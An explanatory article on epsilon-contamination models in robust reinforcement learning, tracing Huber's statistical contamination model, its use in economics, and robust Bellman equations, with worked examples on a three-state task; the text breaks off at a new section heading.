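# Epsilon-contamination models in robust reinforcement learning: planning for a world that departs from the simulator

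## Training in one environment and acting in another

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward over time. Engineers often train the agent in a simulator, because mistakes on a real robot are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, and then transfer the learned behaviour to the robot. Robust reinforcement learning deals with differences between the simulator and the real world. The ε-contamination model, which goes back to the statistician Peter Huber's work in the 1960s, describes these differences with a single number, ε. At each step, the world behaves like the simulator with probability 1−ε, and an adversary decides what happens with probability ε.

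### A task small enough to solve by hand

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and a transition kernel that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

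*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) works through a task with three states, here called Start, Good and Bad. At Start, the agent goes left or right. Suppose left leads to Good with probability 0.9 and to Bad with probability 0.1, and right reverses those probabilities. The agent always returns to Start from either Good or Bad. It receives a reward of 1 each time it leaves Good, and nothing otherwise.

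How much is it worth to be at Start? That depends on the policy, and on how much the agent cares about later rewards. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, fixes the second part: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its size. The value of a state is the expected sum of all rewards from there on, with those weights. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1−γ), a quantity known as the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9 it is ten steps. For the policy that always goes left, the values satisfy

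V(Start) = 0.9 × [0.9 V(Good) + 0.1 V(Bad)]

V(Good) = 1 + 0.9 V(Start)

V(Bad) = 0.9 V(Start)

and solving them gives V(Start) ≈ 4.26. Always going right gives 0.47.

With two policies to compare, one can simply compute both. In general there are far too many, and the way round this is the Bellman equation, which the values of the best policy satisfy:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′) ]

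Here r(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s, and the sum runs over next states s′. The equation reduces an infinite-horizon problem to a single step, given the values of the next states. We can solve it by starting from any guess for V and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.9, 66 passes are enough to cut the error by a factor of a thousand.

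The quantity in square brackets is called Q(s,a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In the example, Q(Start, left) is 4.26 and Q(Start, right) is 3.54. The second value is much higher than 0.47 because the agent goes right only once and then returns to going left. The best policy takes the action with the largest Q in each state, so it can be read directly from the Q-values.

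### Learning from single transitions

All of this requires the kernel p. An agent in a simulator usually doesn't have the table; it can only act and see where it lands. Q-learning, the standard method for this situation, keeps an estimate of every Q-value and corrects one entry after each observed transition from s to s′:

Q(s,a) ← (1−α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

The step size α sets how far an entry moves towards the new evidence. Suppose every entry starts at 0 and α = 0.5. The agent leaves Good, collects 1 and arrives at Start, so the entry for the action it took in Good becomes 0.5 × (1 + 0) = 0.5. Later it goes left from Start and lands in Good, and the entry for (Start, left) becomes 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. Each update uses the single observed s′ in place of the Bellman equation's sum over next states. This is noisy but right on average, and with suitably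 shrinking step sizes and enough visits to every state and action, the errors cancel out.

The alternative is to estimate the kernel itself by counting transitions, then plan as if the estimate were exact. This needs fewer samples than Q-learning but more memory, since for S states and A actions the kernel has S²A entries while Q-learning stores SA. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives the sample count for accuracy η (the permitted error of a learned value) as SA/((1−γ)³η²) for the counting method and SA/((1−γ)⁴η²) for plain Q-learning, leaving out constants and logarithms. It also reports a lower bound showing that the extra factor of 1/(1−γ) for plain Q-learning is not an artefact of the proof.

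Both methods find the right answer for the environment that produced the samples.

### Why the two kernels differ

The nominal kernel, p, is the kernel of the training environment, and the deployment kernel, p′, is the kernel of the environment where the agent will eventually act. Wang and Zou (2021) observe in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* that most work on reinforcement learning relies on the two being the same. If left instead leads to Good with probability 0.3 in deployment, and right with probability 0.7, the agent trained on p still goes left and earns 1.42, when going right would have earned 3.32. More simulator samples would only have made the agent more certain about going left, because they would also have come from p.

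*Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2021) attributes the gap between the simulator and the real system mainly to approximation error in the model, changes in the real system over time, and possible adversarial interference. Its example is a mobile robot whose real friction, mass, sensor noise and action delays differ from the simulator's defaults. More careful measurement can reduce some of these differences, but not all of them. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, lists contact between surfaces as one of the hard cases to simulate, because a contact can alternate between sticking, slipping and separating. Even the choice of numerical integration method affects the size of the gap.

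We shouldn't expect these errors to mostly average out like noise, because training searches for high reward in the simulator and so tends to find errors that favour the agent. The same survey warns that a policy may learn to exploit inaccurate dynamics and then perform worse in the real world. Panaganti and Kalathil prove that for some problems, a policy that ignores the mismatch has worst-case performance no better than that of a random policy. These problems are constructed, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary simulators come close to this.

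A simulator can differ from the real environment in more than its transition kernel. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) separates errors in the next state from errors in the reward and errors in what the agent observes. The contamination model covers only errors in the next state. It assumes that the reward function is correct and that the agent sees the true state.

### Planning for the worst kernel in a set

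One popular response is to randomise the simulator during training, so that the agent meets many frictions and masses. This works if the real system resembles something in the random mix, a premise that *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) spells out. Robust reinforcement learning asks for a guarantee instead. The designer names a set of kernels, the uncertainty set, and looks for the policy whose value under the worst kernel in the set is as high as possible:

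maximise over policies ( minimum over kernels in the set of the policy's value )

The inner minimum is the robust value of the policy. It is common to describe the problem as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary, sometimes called Nature, answers with the kernel that hurts it most. Nobody has to believe that the world is hostile. The adversary is a device for computing a lower bound: if p′ belongs to the set, the policy earns at least its robust value in deployment. (For suitable sets a worst-case version of the Bellman equation computes that value, with a minimum over the set in place of the sum over next states.)

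The resulting policy depends on the choice of uncertainty set. According to *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a weak adversary may miss changes that the agent will face, while an overly strong one makes the agent impractically cautious.

### The contamination set

For each state s and action a, the contamination set consists of all distributions over next states of the form

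(1−ε) p(·|s,a) + ε q

where q can be any distribution over states whatsoever. Read aloud, it is a coin toss at every step. With probability 1−ε the coin comes up heads and the simulator's kernel produces the next state. With probability ε it comes up tails and the adversary names the next state, which may be one that the simulator never produces from there. At ε = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and at ε = 1 the agent's actions have no influence on where it goes.

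Even a small ε can add up to a large risk over many steps, because each transition has probability ε of following an arbitrary distribution instead of the simulator's. With ε = 0.05, the chance of this happening at least once in ten steps is about 40%.

In the three-state task with ε = 0.2, the adversary's best move is always to send the agent to Bad. Left now reaches Good with probability 0.72, and one in five trips back to Start ends in Bad instead. The value of always going left falls from 4.26 to 3.09, but left is still the better action.

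A deployment kernel belongs to the set exactly when no next state has lost more than a share ε of its nominal probability. In the earlier example, going left reaches Good with probability 0.9 in the simulator but 0.3 in deployment, a loss of two thirds, so the set contains the deployment kernel only if ε is at least 2/3. At ε = 2/3, the robust value is 0.83 for going left and 0.09 for going right, so a robust planner still goes left. In deployment it earns 1.42, which is above the guaranteed 0.83 but less than half of what going right would have earned. The planner's choice is still correct given p and ε, because the set also contains kernels under which going right is nearly worthless. A robust policy guarantees a minimum performance across the set, but it may not be the best policy for the deployment environment.

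Other papers use "ε-contamination" to mean corrupted training data. In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021), an adversary tampers with up to a fraction ε of the training episodes, and the goal is to learn a policy that does well in the clean environment. This is the reverse of the setting here, where the contamination affects deployment rather than training.

### What exactly is unknown

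Many papers in this area present methods for learning a robust policy under an "unknown uncertainty set". This can mean that p, ε or p′ is unknown, and each case calls for a quite different remedy.

The uncertainty set is centred on the nominal kernel p, so an agent that can only sample from the simulator knows neither p nor the set. Simulator samples are enough to estimate both. Panaganti and Kalathil draw a fixed number of next states for every state and action, use the observed frequencies as an estimate of p, and build a set of the same size around the estimate. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) does the same for one of the three set shapes that Panaganti and Kalathil treat, the one that limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Wang and Zou estimate p from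 a single transition by putting probability 1 on the state that occurred.

No number of simulator samples can reveal the contamination level ε. If two factories train robots in the same simulator, and one has a floor that matches the simulated floor while the other has an oily floor, their training data are statistically identical. No algorithm that sees only those data can tell which factory needs the larger ε. The value has to come from data about the deployment environment or from somebody's judgement. Wang and Zou call ε a design parameter and assume that the algorithm has it, and Panaganti and Kalathil treat the size of their uncertainty sets the same way. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats ε as a parameter that controls how much uncertainty there is.

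This is a reasonable division of labour, but it limits what the theorems show. A convergence proof for an "unknown uncertainty set" in this sense guarantees that the agent finds the robust policy for the ε the user chose, not that this ε is large enough to cover the real world.

(There is a setting where the size of the set does come from data. Grand-Clément considers a planner with a limited record of transitions and builds the set from confidence intervals around the observed frequencies. If the record comes from the real system, such a set covers sampling error and shrinks as the record grows. A simulator's modelling error doesn't shrink when the simulator runs for longer.)

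A planner who knows p and ε exactly still does not know the deployment kernel p′. The model is designed for this case, because a planner who knew p′ would solve the ordinary Bellman equation for it and would not need an uncertainty set.

### Notation

Below, agents maximise rewards, ε always means the contamination level, and η means accuracy. Conventions in the papers vary. Wang and Zou minimise costs, so their worst case is a maximum over the contamination set instead of a minimum, but the two conventions are equivalent after a change of sign. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the same set using δ instead of ε. Most confusingly, nearly all work on sample counts uses ε for accuracy.

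| Source | Agent's aim | Size of the uncertainty set | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and Zou | minimise cost | R | ε |
| Panaganti and Kalathil | maximise reward | c with subscript r (other set shapes) | ε |
| *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* | maximise reward | δ | ε |
| Chen and colleagues | maximise reward | σ (other set shapes) | ε |

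## 1964 to 2006: Huber's contamination model and what it assumes

The contamination set began as a description of bad measurements. An astronomer who measures the position of a star many times gets readings that scatter around the true position, and the usual assumption is that the errors follow a normal distribution. In 1964 Huber weakened this assumption. He supposed that the errors follow

F = (1−ε)Φ + εH

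where Φ is the standard normal distribution, H is an unknown distribution and ε is a known number. A share ε of the readings may then contain gross errors, such as a misread dial or a slip in copying. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits Huber's paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to be approximately valid.

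### Finding the centre of contaminated samples

The obvious way for an astronomer to estimate a star's position from repeated readings is to take their mean. A few years before Huber, the statistician John Tukey had shown that errors that are only slightly non-normal can make such estimates much less precise. If a tenth of the readings have ten times the usual standard deviation, the variance of the mean is 0.9 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9 times as large, so the astronomer needs nearly eleven times as many readings for the same precision.

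Much smaller contamination can matter too. *Robust Estimation*, a survey from 1973, describes a dispute between Ronald Fisher and Arthur Eddington about how to measure the spread of data. Fisher stressed that for exactly normal data the mean absolute deviation is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation. In one of Tukey's contamination models, ε = 0.0018 is enough to reverse the ranking. That is fewer than two bad readings in a thousand, too few to notice by looking at the data.

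Huber's remedy starts from the fact that the mean is the number T that minimises the sum of the squared errors (x − T)². He replaced the square with a function that grows more slowly for large errors:

ρ(t) = t²/2 if |t| < k, and k|t| − k²/2 otherwise

The readings 9, 10, 10, 11 and 60 have a mean of 20. With k = 1.4, Huber's estimate is 10.35, and it stays at 10.35 if the last reading is 6,000 instead of 60, because every reading further than k from the estimate has the same size of influence on it. The best k depends on ε and is about 1.4 for ε = 0.05. It grows without limit as ε goes to 0, where the estimate becomes the mean, and shrinks to 0 as ε goes to 1, where the estimate becomes the median.

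Huber proved that the function above is best in the sense that, among estimators of this general type, it minimizes the largest variance that any symmetric H could cause in large samples. So robust statistics had the same worst-case structure as robust planning from the start. The worst distribution is normal in the middle with exponential tails. Huber wrote that he had expected much heavier tails. But an estimator that limits the influence of very distant errors is harmed little by them, and more by errors that could be mistaken for valid readings.

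The restriction to symmetric H matters because, if the gross errors can all lie on one side, several centres are compatible with the same F, and no amount of data is enough to tell which is correct. Prasad, Balakrishnan and Ravikumar (2019), in *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation*, cite a lower bound showing that when the clean distribution has variance at most σ², every estimator has an error of order σ√ε, even with unlimited samples.

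### Limiting the weight of one observation

Huber's next paper, *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test* (1965), dealt with choosing between two hypotheses. The classical test multiplies the ratios p₁(x)/p₀(x), one for each observation x, and favours the second hypothesis if the product is large. Huber pointed out that a single factor close to zero or infinity can outweigh all the others.

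For example, suppose the two hypotheses are normal distributions with variance 1, the first with mean 0 and the second with mean 1. Each observation x then multiplies the likelihood ratio by exp(x − 0.5). Ten observations at 0 give a ratio of about 0.007, which strongly favours the first hypothesis. One more observation at 20, which is extremely unlikely under either hypothesis, multiplies the ratio by about 290 million, so the test now overwhelmingly favours the second.

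Huber's solution is to clip each factor between two fixed numbers. With limits of 0.2 and 5, the eleven observations give a product of 0.034, so the majority still decides. He proved that a clipped test has the best worst-case performance when the true distribution lies in a suitable neighbourhood of one of the two hypotheses. He also remarked that the discordant minority may be a prime source of information for improving the model, so his result should not be read as advice to discard outliers. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) extends the test to hypotheses that each contain many distributions, and to experimenters who decide when to stop as the data come in.

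The clipping limits depend on ε, just as k does. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, consider this a serious practical defect because ε can't be estimated from the contaminated samples when H is unrestricted. They construct a test that doesn't require ε. Enough contamination, however, can make two hypotheses indistinguishable by any test. Suppose one hypothesis gives two outcomes the probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and the other gives them (0.6, 0.4). Once ε reaches 1/11, the distribution (6/11, 5/11) is a contaminated version of both, and if it generates the data, no test can identify the right hypothesis.

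In Huber's model, the statistician has contaminated samples and wants to learn about the clean distribution behind them. In robust reinforcement learning, the samples are usually clean and the contamination comes in deployment, although a smaller body of work since 2019 treats the simulator as contaminated. This difference affects how outliers should be handled. Huber's methods reduce their influence because they are errors that carry no information about the clean distribution. An outlier in deployment is an event that really happens to the robot, so the planner has to give it full weight.

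### The worst average over the set

To count it, a planner needs the lowest expected value that any distribution in the set can produce. Let V(x) be the value of state x, and suppose the next state follows (1−ε)p + εq. The expected value of the next state is then

(1−ε)·E_p[V] + ε·E_q[V]

where E_p and E_q are averages under p and q. The adversary controls only q, which appears only in the second term. An average can't be lower than the smallest number that goes into it, so E_q[V] is at least min V, and the adversary achieves exactly min V by putting all of q on a state with the lowest value. Therefore

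worst-case E[V] = (1−ε)·E_p[V] + ε·min V

In the three-state task of the previous section, the policy that always goes left has ordinary values of 4.84 for Good, 4.26 for Start and 3.84 for Bad. The expected value of the state after going left is 0.9 × 4.84 + 0.1 × 3.84 = 4.74. With ε = 0.2, the worst-case value is 0.8 × 4.74 + 0.2 × 3.84 = 4.56.

This formula explains much of the model's popularity. For most uncertainty sets, the planner has to solve a new optimisation problem for every state and action to find the worst distribution. Under the contamination model, it needs an ordinary average under p, which samples can estimate, and one number that is the same for the whole table. Wang and Zou (2022), in *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give this simplicity as a reason for choosing the set.

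The drawback of this simplicity is that the minimum in min V runs over every state in the table, including states that p never reaches from the current one. If one of the states is "at the bottom of the stairs, broken", the adversary can send the robot there from any room in the building. Adding such a state to the table lowers the worst-case expectation everywhere, even if the simulator's transitions between the other states stay the same.

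### From bad data to uncertain beliefs

Economists arrived at the same set through Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where a person knows the probabilities, and uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown. A contamination set is a natural way to describe a person who has a best guess p but doesn't fully trust it. *Search and Knightian uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2004) uses sets of probabilities to study an unemployed worker who receives one wage offer per period. She can accept the offer and earn that wage from then on, or refuse it, receive an unemployment benefit c, and wait for the next offer. Her best policy is to accept any offer at or above a reservation wage R.

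The worst-case formula gives R directly. The opportunity to consider another offer w is worth max(w, R), since she can refuse anything below R. Under contamination, the adversary's best move is to make the next offer one that she refuses, so the opportunity is worth (1−ε)·E_p[max(w, R)] + ε·R. Setting the value of accepting R equal to the value of waiting, and rearranging, gives

R = c + (1−ε) · γ/(1−γ) · E_p[max(w − R, 0)]

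Kishishita, Nishimura and Ozaki (2023), in *Search and Knightian Uncertainty Revisited*, solve this equation for wages that are uniformly distributed. With γ = 0.9 and a benefit of 0.25, their solution gives the following reservation wages:

| Wages in the worker's best guess | ε | Reservation wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| uniform between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0 | 0.56 |
| uniform between 0 and 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
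| uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.2 | 0.66 |
| uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

From the first row to the second, the average wage stays the same but the spread doubles. The worker becomes choosier, because she benefits from the better offers and can refuse the worse ones. In the last two rows she trusts the wage distribution less and becomes less choosy. This contrast is the main result of the 2004 paper, which had circulated since 2001 as *Search under the Knightian Uncertainty*. Making a simulator noisier is therefore no substitute for planning with a contamination set, since in this example the two changes move the best policy in opposite directions.

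Contamination can make people act sooner or later, depending on the decision. *Knightian uncertainty and macroeconomics*, a summary of a research project, reports that it shortens a job search but delays the exercise of a real option, an opportunity to invest. A worker who accepts a job is no longer exposed to the unknown distribution, whereas an investor who exercises the option becomes exposed to it.

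Kishishita and colleagues also show how much the job-search result depends on pessimism. They give the worker a degree of optimism α, so that she evaluates a gamble by α times its best expectation over the set plus (1−α) times its worst. In the example above, starting from ε = 0, an α of about 0.16 is enough to cancel the effect of a small increase in ε, and a larger α reverses it. For very patient workers, almost any optimism is enough to reverse it. The contamination set describes what the worker doesn't know, and considering only its worst member is a separate assumption. Researchers in robust reinforcement learning make that assumption because they want a guarantee that holds across the whole set.

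### Axioms for a contaminated belief

In *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination*, published in *Economic Theory*, Nishimura and Ozaki (2006) ask what we would have to observe in a person's choices to conclude that she reasons in this way. The working version (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) lists seven axioms about how a person ranks gambles. The first five come from earlier work by David Schmeidler and include consistency requirements, such as never preferring a gamble that is worse in every state of the world.

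The last two are specific to contamination. One requires that no gamble is better than a lottery that pays the gamble's best outcome with probability 1−ε and its worst with probability ε. The other requires that, once we set aside a fixed weight ε on the worst outcome, the rest of the ranking follows the ordinary rules of expected utility. Nishimura and Ozaki prove that a person satisfies all seven axioms exactly when she ranks gambles by

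(1−ε)·E_μ[u] + ε·min u

for some probability distribution μ and some utility function u. This is the worst-case expectation again, with μ in the role of p. At ε = 0 the axioms reduce to a standard set for ordinary expected utility.

A person who values bets by their worst-case expected payoff under ε-contamination can make choices that no single probability distribution explains. Suppose her best guess is that an urn contains equal numbers of red and black balls, with ε = 0.2. A bet that pays 1 if the ball is red is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to her, and so is the same bet on black. She prefers a bet that pays 1 if a coin she knows to be fair lands heads, which is worth 0.5. Under a single distribution, the probabilities of red and black would sum to 1, so at least one of the urn bets would be worth 0.5 or more.

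The theorem makes the formula coherent as a decision rule, but it doesn't help us choose ε for a robot. It allows any ε in [0, 1), and two people who satisfy the axioms may have very different values. Kishishita and colleagues add that in such worst-case models, the size of the set represents both how much a person doesn't know and how much she dislikes not knowing it. Similarly, an engineer who chooses ε = 0.2 may believe that a fifth of the simulator's probability is unreliable, or she may simply want a cautious robot. Only the first is a claim about the deployment environment that evidence could refute.

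### Adding an event is cheap, removing one is not

To test ε as a claim about the environment, we can use the membership condition from the previous section. In symbols, p′ belongs to the contamination set exactly when

p′(x) ≥ (1−ε)·p(x) for every state x

If p′ = (1−ε)p + εq, then p′(x) ≥ (1−ε)p(x) for every x, because εq(x) is never negative. Conversely, suppose the inequality holds and define q(x) = [p′(x) − (1−ε)p(x)]/ε. No entry of q is negative, and the entries sum to [1 − (1−ε)]/ε = 1, so q is a probability distribution and p′ = (1−ε)p + εq.

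Solving the inequality for ε gives the smallest level that covers p′:

smallest sufficient ε = 1 − min p′(x)/p(x)

where the minimum runs over the states that p can reach. Probabilists call this quantity the separation distance. It depends only on the state that loses the largest share of its nominal probability, and it can be very different from the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that p and p′ assign to any event. Three cases show how different:

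| Nominal p | Deployment p′ | Total variation | Smallest sufficient ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (1, 0) | 0.01 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When p = (0.5, 0.5) and p′ = (0.6, 0.4), the second state keeps 0.4/0.5 = 80% of its probability, so ε has to be 0.2, which is twice the total variation distance. The adversary uses q = (1, 0), which gives 0.8 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.2 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0.4).

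The other two cases use the same pair of distributions with the roles swapped. If an event has probability 0.01 in the simulator but never occurs in the world, the smallest sufficient ε is 1, because the event loses all of its probability. The set then contains every distribution, so the planner gains nothing from the simulator. If the event instead has probability 0.01 in the world and is missing from the simulator, ε = 0.01 is enough. A small ε therefore covers a world that adds rare events, but not one that lacks events found in the simulator. Changes in the frequency of an existing event follow the same pattern. If a fault has probability 0.01 in the simulator and 0.02 in the world, the smallest sufficient ε is about 0.0101. If the fault's probability in the world is 0.005, the smallest sufficient ε is 0.5.

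The planner's guarantee holds whenever the real distribution is in the contamination set, but it can also hold when it isn't. If the simulator includes a crash that can't happen in the real world, and crashing is worse than the alternative, the lower bound holds even with ε = 0. The bound can fail when the simulator includes a rare benefit that the real world lacks. Suppose the simulator gives a robot a 1% chance of finding a charging station worth 100, and every other state is worth 0. If the station in the real building has closed, the true value is 0, but the planner's worst-case expectation is (1−ε) × 1, which is higher for every ε below 1. A contamination set therefore protects well against hazards that the simulator lacks but poorly against opportunities that exist only in the simulator, which are among the errors that training tends to exploit.

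Every member of a contamination set of level ε lies within total variation distance ε of p, so the corresponding total variation set contains the contamination set. The reverse containment fails badly, as the case with ε = 1 shows. Sets that limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p′ from p have the opposite asymmetry. Removing an event of probability 0.01 gives a divergence of only about 0.01, while adding any event that the simulator lacks makes the divergence infinite. Wang and Zou mention that inequalities connect the contamination set to these other sets. That is true of total variation, but no such inequality guarantees that ε is small when the divergence is small.

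### Faults, attacks and steady errors

Wang and Zou recommend the model for random perturbations, adversarial attacks and outliers. It fits rare, brief faults well. If a robot's gripper works as simulated 98% of the time and drops the object otherwise, ε = 0.02 accounts for the drops, and the engineer doesn't need to know where the object will land.

A lasting fault is harder to handle because, after a wheel breaks, every later transition differs from the simulated one. The wheel's condition therefore has to become part of the state. The break itself is then a rare new event, which the model handles easily, but the simulator must also describe reasonably well how a robot with a broken wheel moves.

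The model covers attacks only if ε bounds their probability at every state and action, because the definition applies to each state and action separately. Suppose an attacker takes control of a robot on one step in fifty. If an attack is equally likely at every step, ε = 0.02 is correct. If the attacker always waits until the robot is at the top of the stairs, where it spends a fiftieth of its time, the overall frequency is the same. But the attacker then controls every transition from that state, so ε has to be 1.

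The model is at its worst with a small error in every transition. Suppose a robot's worn wheels carry it 99 centimetres whenever the simulator predicts one metre. If the table divides the floor into one-centimetre cells, the robot always lands one cell short. The predicted cell has probability 1 in the simulator and 0 in the world, so the smallest sufficient ε is 1. If the cells are a metre wide and the robot's position within its cell is random, it misses the predicted cell about once in a hundred steps, and ε = 0.01 is enough. The ε required for the same physical error therefore depends on the resolution of the table.

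Random noise in the simulator doesn't solve this problem. Shifting a normal distribution by a tenth of its standard deviation produces a total variation distance of only about 0.04, but the ratio p′(x)/p(x) falls towards zero far out in one tail, so again no ε below 1 is sufficient. Prasad and colleagues write that Huber's contaminating distribution can represent subtle deviations as well as gross corruptions, but this is true only of deviations that leave nearly all of the original probability in place, which a shift doesn't. Shifts are a problem because the definition contains no notion of distance between states, so landing a centimetre short counts the same as landing at the bottom of the stairs. Errors in friction and mass, which are standard examples of simulator faults, mostly produce such shifts.

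A single ε also has to be large enough to cover the simulator's largest error. If one transition is half as likely in deployment as in the simulator, ε must be at least 0.5 for every state and action, even if the simulator is exact everywhere else. The worst-case formula also works with a separate ε for each state-action pair, but an engineer would then have to justify SA values instead of one.

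## 1973 to 2013: Planning against a known set of transition probabilities

The worst-case formula of the previous section covers a single transition, but a robot makes thousands, and the adversary can interfere with each one. Operations researchers were studying this multi-step problem decades before anyone in reinforcement learning borrowed Huber's set. In *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, Satia and Lave (1973) studied planning when the transition probabilities aren't known exactly. In their game-theoretic version, the planner prepares for either the worst possible probabilities or the best. In their Bayesian version, the planner has beliefs about which probabilities are likely, and the worst-case and best-case plans give lower and upper bounds on the planner's expected reward.

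Early uncertainty sets were often lists of linear inequalities. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, gave each state and action its own list. The inequalities can express a confidence limit or a remark such as "a delay is at least twice as likely as a breakdown". Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, objected that general sets of this kind add a lot of computation. They also argued that separate intervals for each probability can describe statistical uncertainty very poorly, which makes policies too cautious.

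### Solving the game one step at a time

The planner's game against nature is zero-sum, so nature gains whatever the planner loses. In *Solving Uncertain Markov Decision Problems* (2001), Bagnell, Ng and Schneider proposed a game of this kind whose equilibrium gives both the best policy and its value under the worst model.

As in ordinary planning, there are far too many policies to try one by one, so the planner would rather solve the game one step at a time with a worst-case Bellman equation. This is legitimate only under a condition on the set. Suppose a plan has two steps, with rewards r₁ and r₂. Nature chooses q₁ for the first transition and q₂ for the second. We would like to write

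min over (q₁, q₂) of E_q₁[ r₁ + γ E_q₂[r₂] ] = min over q₁ of E_q₁[ r₁ + γ · min over q₂ of E_q₂[r₂] ]

On the right-hand side, nature chooses the worst second step first, and then the worst first step given the result. The two sides are equal if every q₂ remains available whatever q₁ nature chooses. If the choice of q₁ rules out some q₂, the right-hand side may combine two choices that nature can't make together, and then it is too low.

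Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, calls this condition rectangularity, a term he takes from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. The name fits because, when two uncertain probabilities each lie in an interval and the adversary can choose them separately, the possible pairs fill a rectangle. A constraint that links them removes part of the rectangle. The contamination set is rectangular by definition, because the adversary picks a separate q for each state and action.

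Iyengar uses an urn to show what goes wrong without rectangularity. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, first announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. A bet that pays 1 if the ball is red has an expected value of exactly 1/3, since a third of the balls are red whatever the mix of blue and green.

A step-by-step planner gets a different answer. Let α be the share of blue balls, which can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The ball is not green with probability 1/3 + α, and given that it isn't green, it is red with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + α). At the first step nature's worst choice is α = 0, so the ball is not green with probability 1/3. At the second step the worst choice is α = 2/3, so a ball that isn't green is red with probability 1/3. The product is 1/9, which requires the urn to have no blue balls at the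 first step and 60 at the second.

### The robust Bellman operator

Write U(s,a) for the set of next-state distributions that nature can choose from after action a in state s. The robust Bellman operator T turns any guess V for the values into a new one:

(TV)(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ · min over q in U(s,a) of Σ q(s′)V(s′) ]

It is a γ-contraction: applying it to two guesses V and W brings them closer together by at least a factor of γ. Iyengar's proof takes only a few lines. Let d be the largest difference between V(s) and W(s) over all states. For every distribution q,

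E_q[V] ≤ E_q[W] + d

because an average of differences can't exceed the largest one. The inequality still holds when we take the minimum over q on both sides. Multiplying by γ, adding the reward and taking the maximum over actions gives (TV)(s) ≤ (TW)(s) + γd. The same argument with V and W swapped gives (TW)(s) ≤ (TV)(s) + γd. Therefore

max over s of |(TV)(s) − (TW)(s)| ≤ γd

It follows that exactly one function V* satisfies TV* = V*, and that applying T repeatedly converges to it from any starting guess, with the same error bound as in the ordinary problem. Satia and Lave had instead evaluated a policy by alternating between computing its values under a fixed kernel and finding the worst kernel for those values. Iyengar points out that they didn't show this procedure converges.

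The contraction proof does not use rectangularity, and the step-by-step recursion gives a definite answer on the urn, 1/9. Rectangularity ensures that V* is the robust value, and Iyengar complains that earlier authors wrote down the recursion without proving this link.

For the contamination set we already know the inner minimum, so the operator becomes

(TV)(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ(1−ε) Σ p(s′|s,a)V(s′) + γε · min V ]

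In the three-state task with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, the first pass from V = 0 gives Good a value of 1 and leaves the others at 0. On the second pass, going left from Start has a value of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.648. The values converge to 3.09 for Start, 3.71 for Good and 2.71 for Bad. Going right once from Start has a value of 2.51, so left remains the better action.

Other sets need an optimisation for every state and action, but this can take little extra computation. Nilim and El Ghaoui developed their version independently and published it in full as *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). They show that for sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the optimisation adds only a logarithmic factor, and they describe the extra computation as practically nothing. Iyengar measured a larger slowdown when he used a quadratic approximation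 to the same sets on random problems with ten actions. Robust and ordinary value iteration needed about the same number of passes, but with 2,000 states the robust version took 650 seconds instead of 136. He regarded the code as unoptimised and the results as preliminary.

Iyengar also measured how robustness affects reward. In random problems about when to stop a process, he estimated the kernel from a simulated record and built a 95% confidence set around the estimate. When the estimate was exactly right, the robust policy earned about 15% less than the ordinary one. Under the worst kernels in the set, it earned more than 2.5 times as much. He suggests that the two policies differ in only a few critical states, so they can choose the same actions most of the time. He tested both policies only on kernels within the set that the robust policy was designed for, so we can't infer how either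 would do under an error outside that set.

### A nature that can change its mind

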